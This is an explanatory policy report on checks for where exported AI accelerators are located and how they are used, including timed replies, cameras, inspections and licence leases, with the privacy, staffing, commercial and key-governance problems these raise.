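| Check | Effectiveness | Access | A way to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers |
| Timed replies | High | Not invasive | A transplanted or copied key at the approved site |
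| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Staged or computer-generated footage |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged equipment |
| Random returns | High | Relatively invasive | Bringing the accelerator back before the deadline |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Replicas and copied labels |

The "high" rating for timed replies is generous, because it depends on the key still being attached to the compute. The rating is fair if the verifier also has chips returned occasionally to test whether the key is still attached.

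Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to have a certificate in its hardware, so that the auditor can tell which camera recorded the video. Like an accelerator's certificate, this certificate identifies the device but not its surroundings, so somebody could move the camera to a room full of borrowed servers. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore place each camera in view of another. To guard against faked live footage, they would also have the auditor ask staff for unexpected actions.

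Inspections also take staff time that BIS may not have. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully close its resource gap. They would let BIS-accredited private auditors do much of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. The allegation about a "friendly" auditor is a reason for BIS, rather than the site or the seller, to choose the auditor.

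Owners and governments may object to access more than to cost. Scher and Thiergart note that on-chip location checks need no visit and may reveal only an accelerator's general location. They also warn that monitoring accelerators after locating them could be politically difficult because of the access it requires. But less revealing checks are weaker. A timing check with 1,000 km of uncertainty reveals little about a data centre to a foreign regulator, but it leaves more room for a relay. Returning an accelerator is less revealing than opening the building, because unplugging it erases its working memory.

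Leases raise a different privacy problem, especially at sites kept offline for security. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per round of licences, so a closed site with 1,000 accelerators would send out about 10 megabytes each time. Random numbers look exactly like encrypted data, so a security officer can't tell by inspection whether someone has hidden secrets in them. The site would have to trust the design of the blocks, which few outsiders could verify in detail.

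Manufacturers also worry about sales. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, published in March 2026, reports that Nvidia has denied Chinese claims that its GPUs contain kill switches or active tracking hardware, and that a requirement to add tracking equipment could make sales to China harder. A lease is likely to meet more resistance than a location report, because it would let someone outside the country stop a customer's work. A flaw would also do more harm. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop a lawful user from computing at all, whereas a flaw in a reporting program produces a false alarm. He would reduce that risk with the same testing that chip designers use for other circuits.

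Technical studies often leave these objections out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to verify and enforce international agreements on AI, but it assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Petrie also sets aside the question of who would decide which chips get licences, though he mentions domestic regulators and countries that have signed an agreement as candidates. If one foreign agency held the only signing key, it could shut down a data centre in Malaysia by not signing new licences. Requiring signatures from any three of five governments would prevent a single government from blocking a licence, but a smuggler would need to persuade or steal keys from only three of them.
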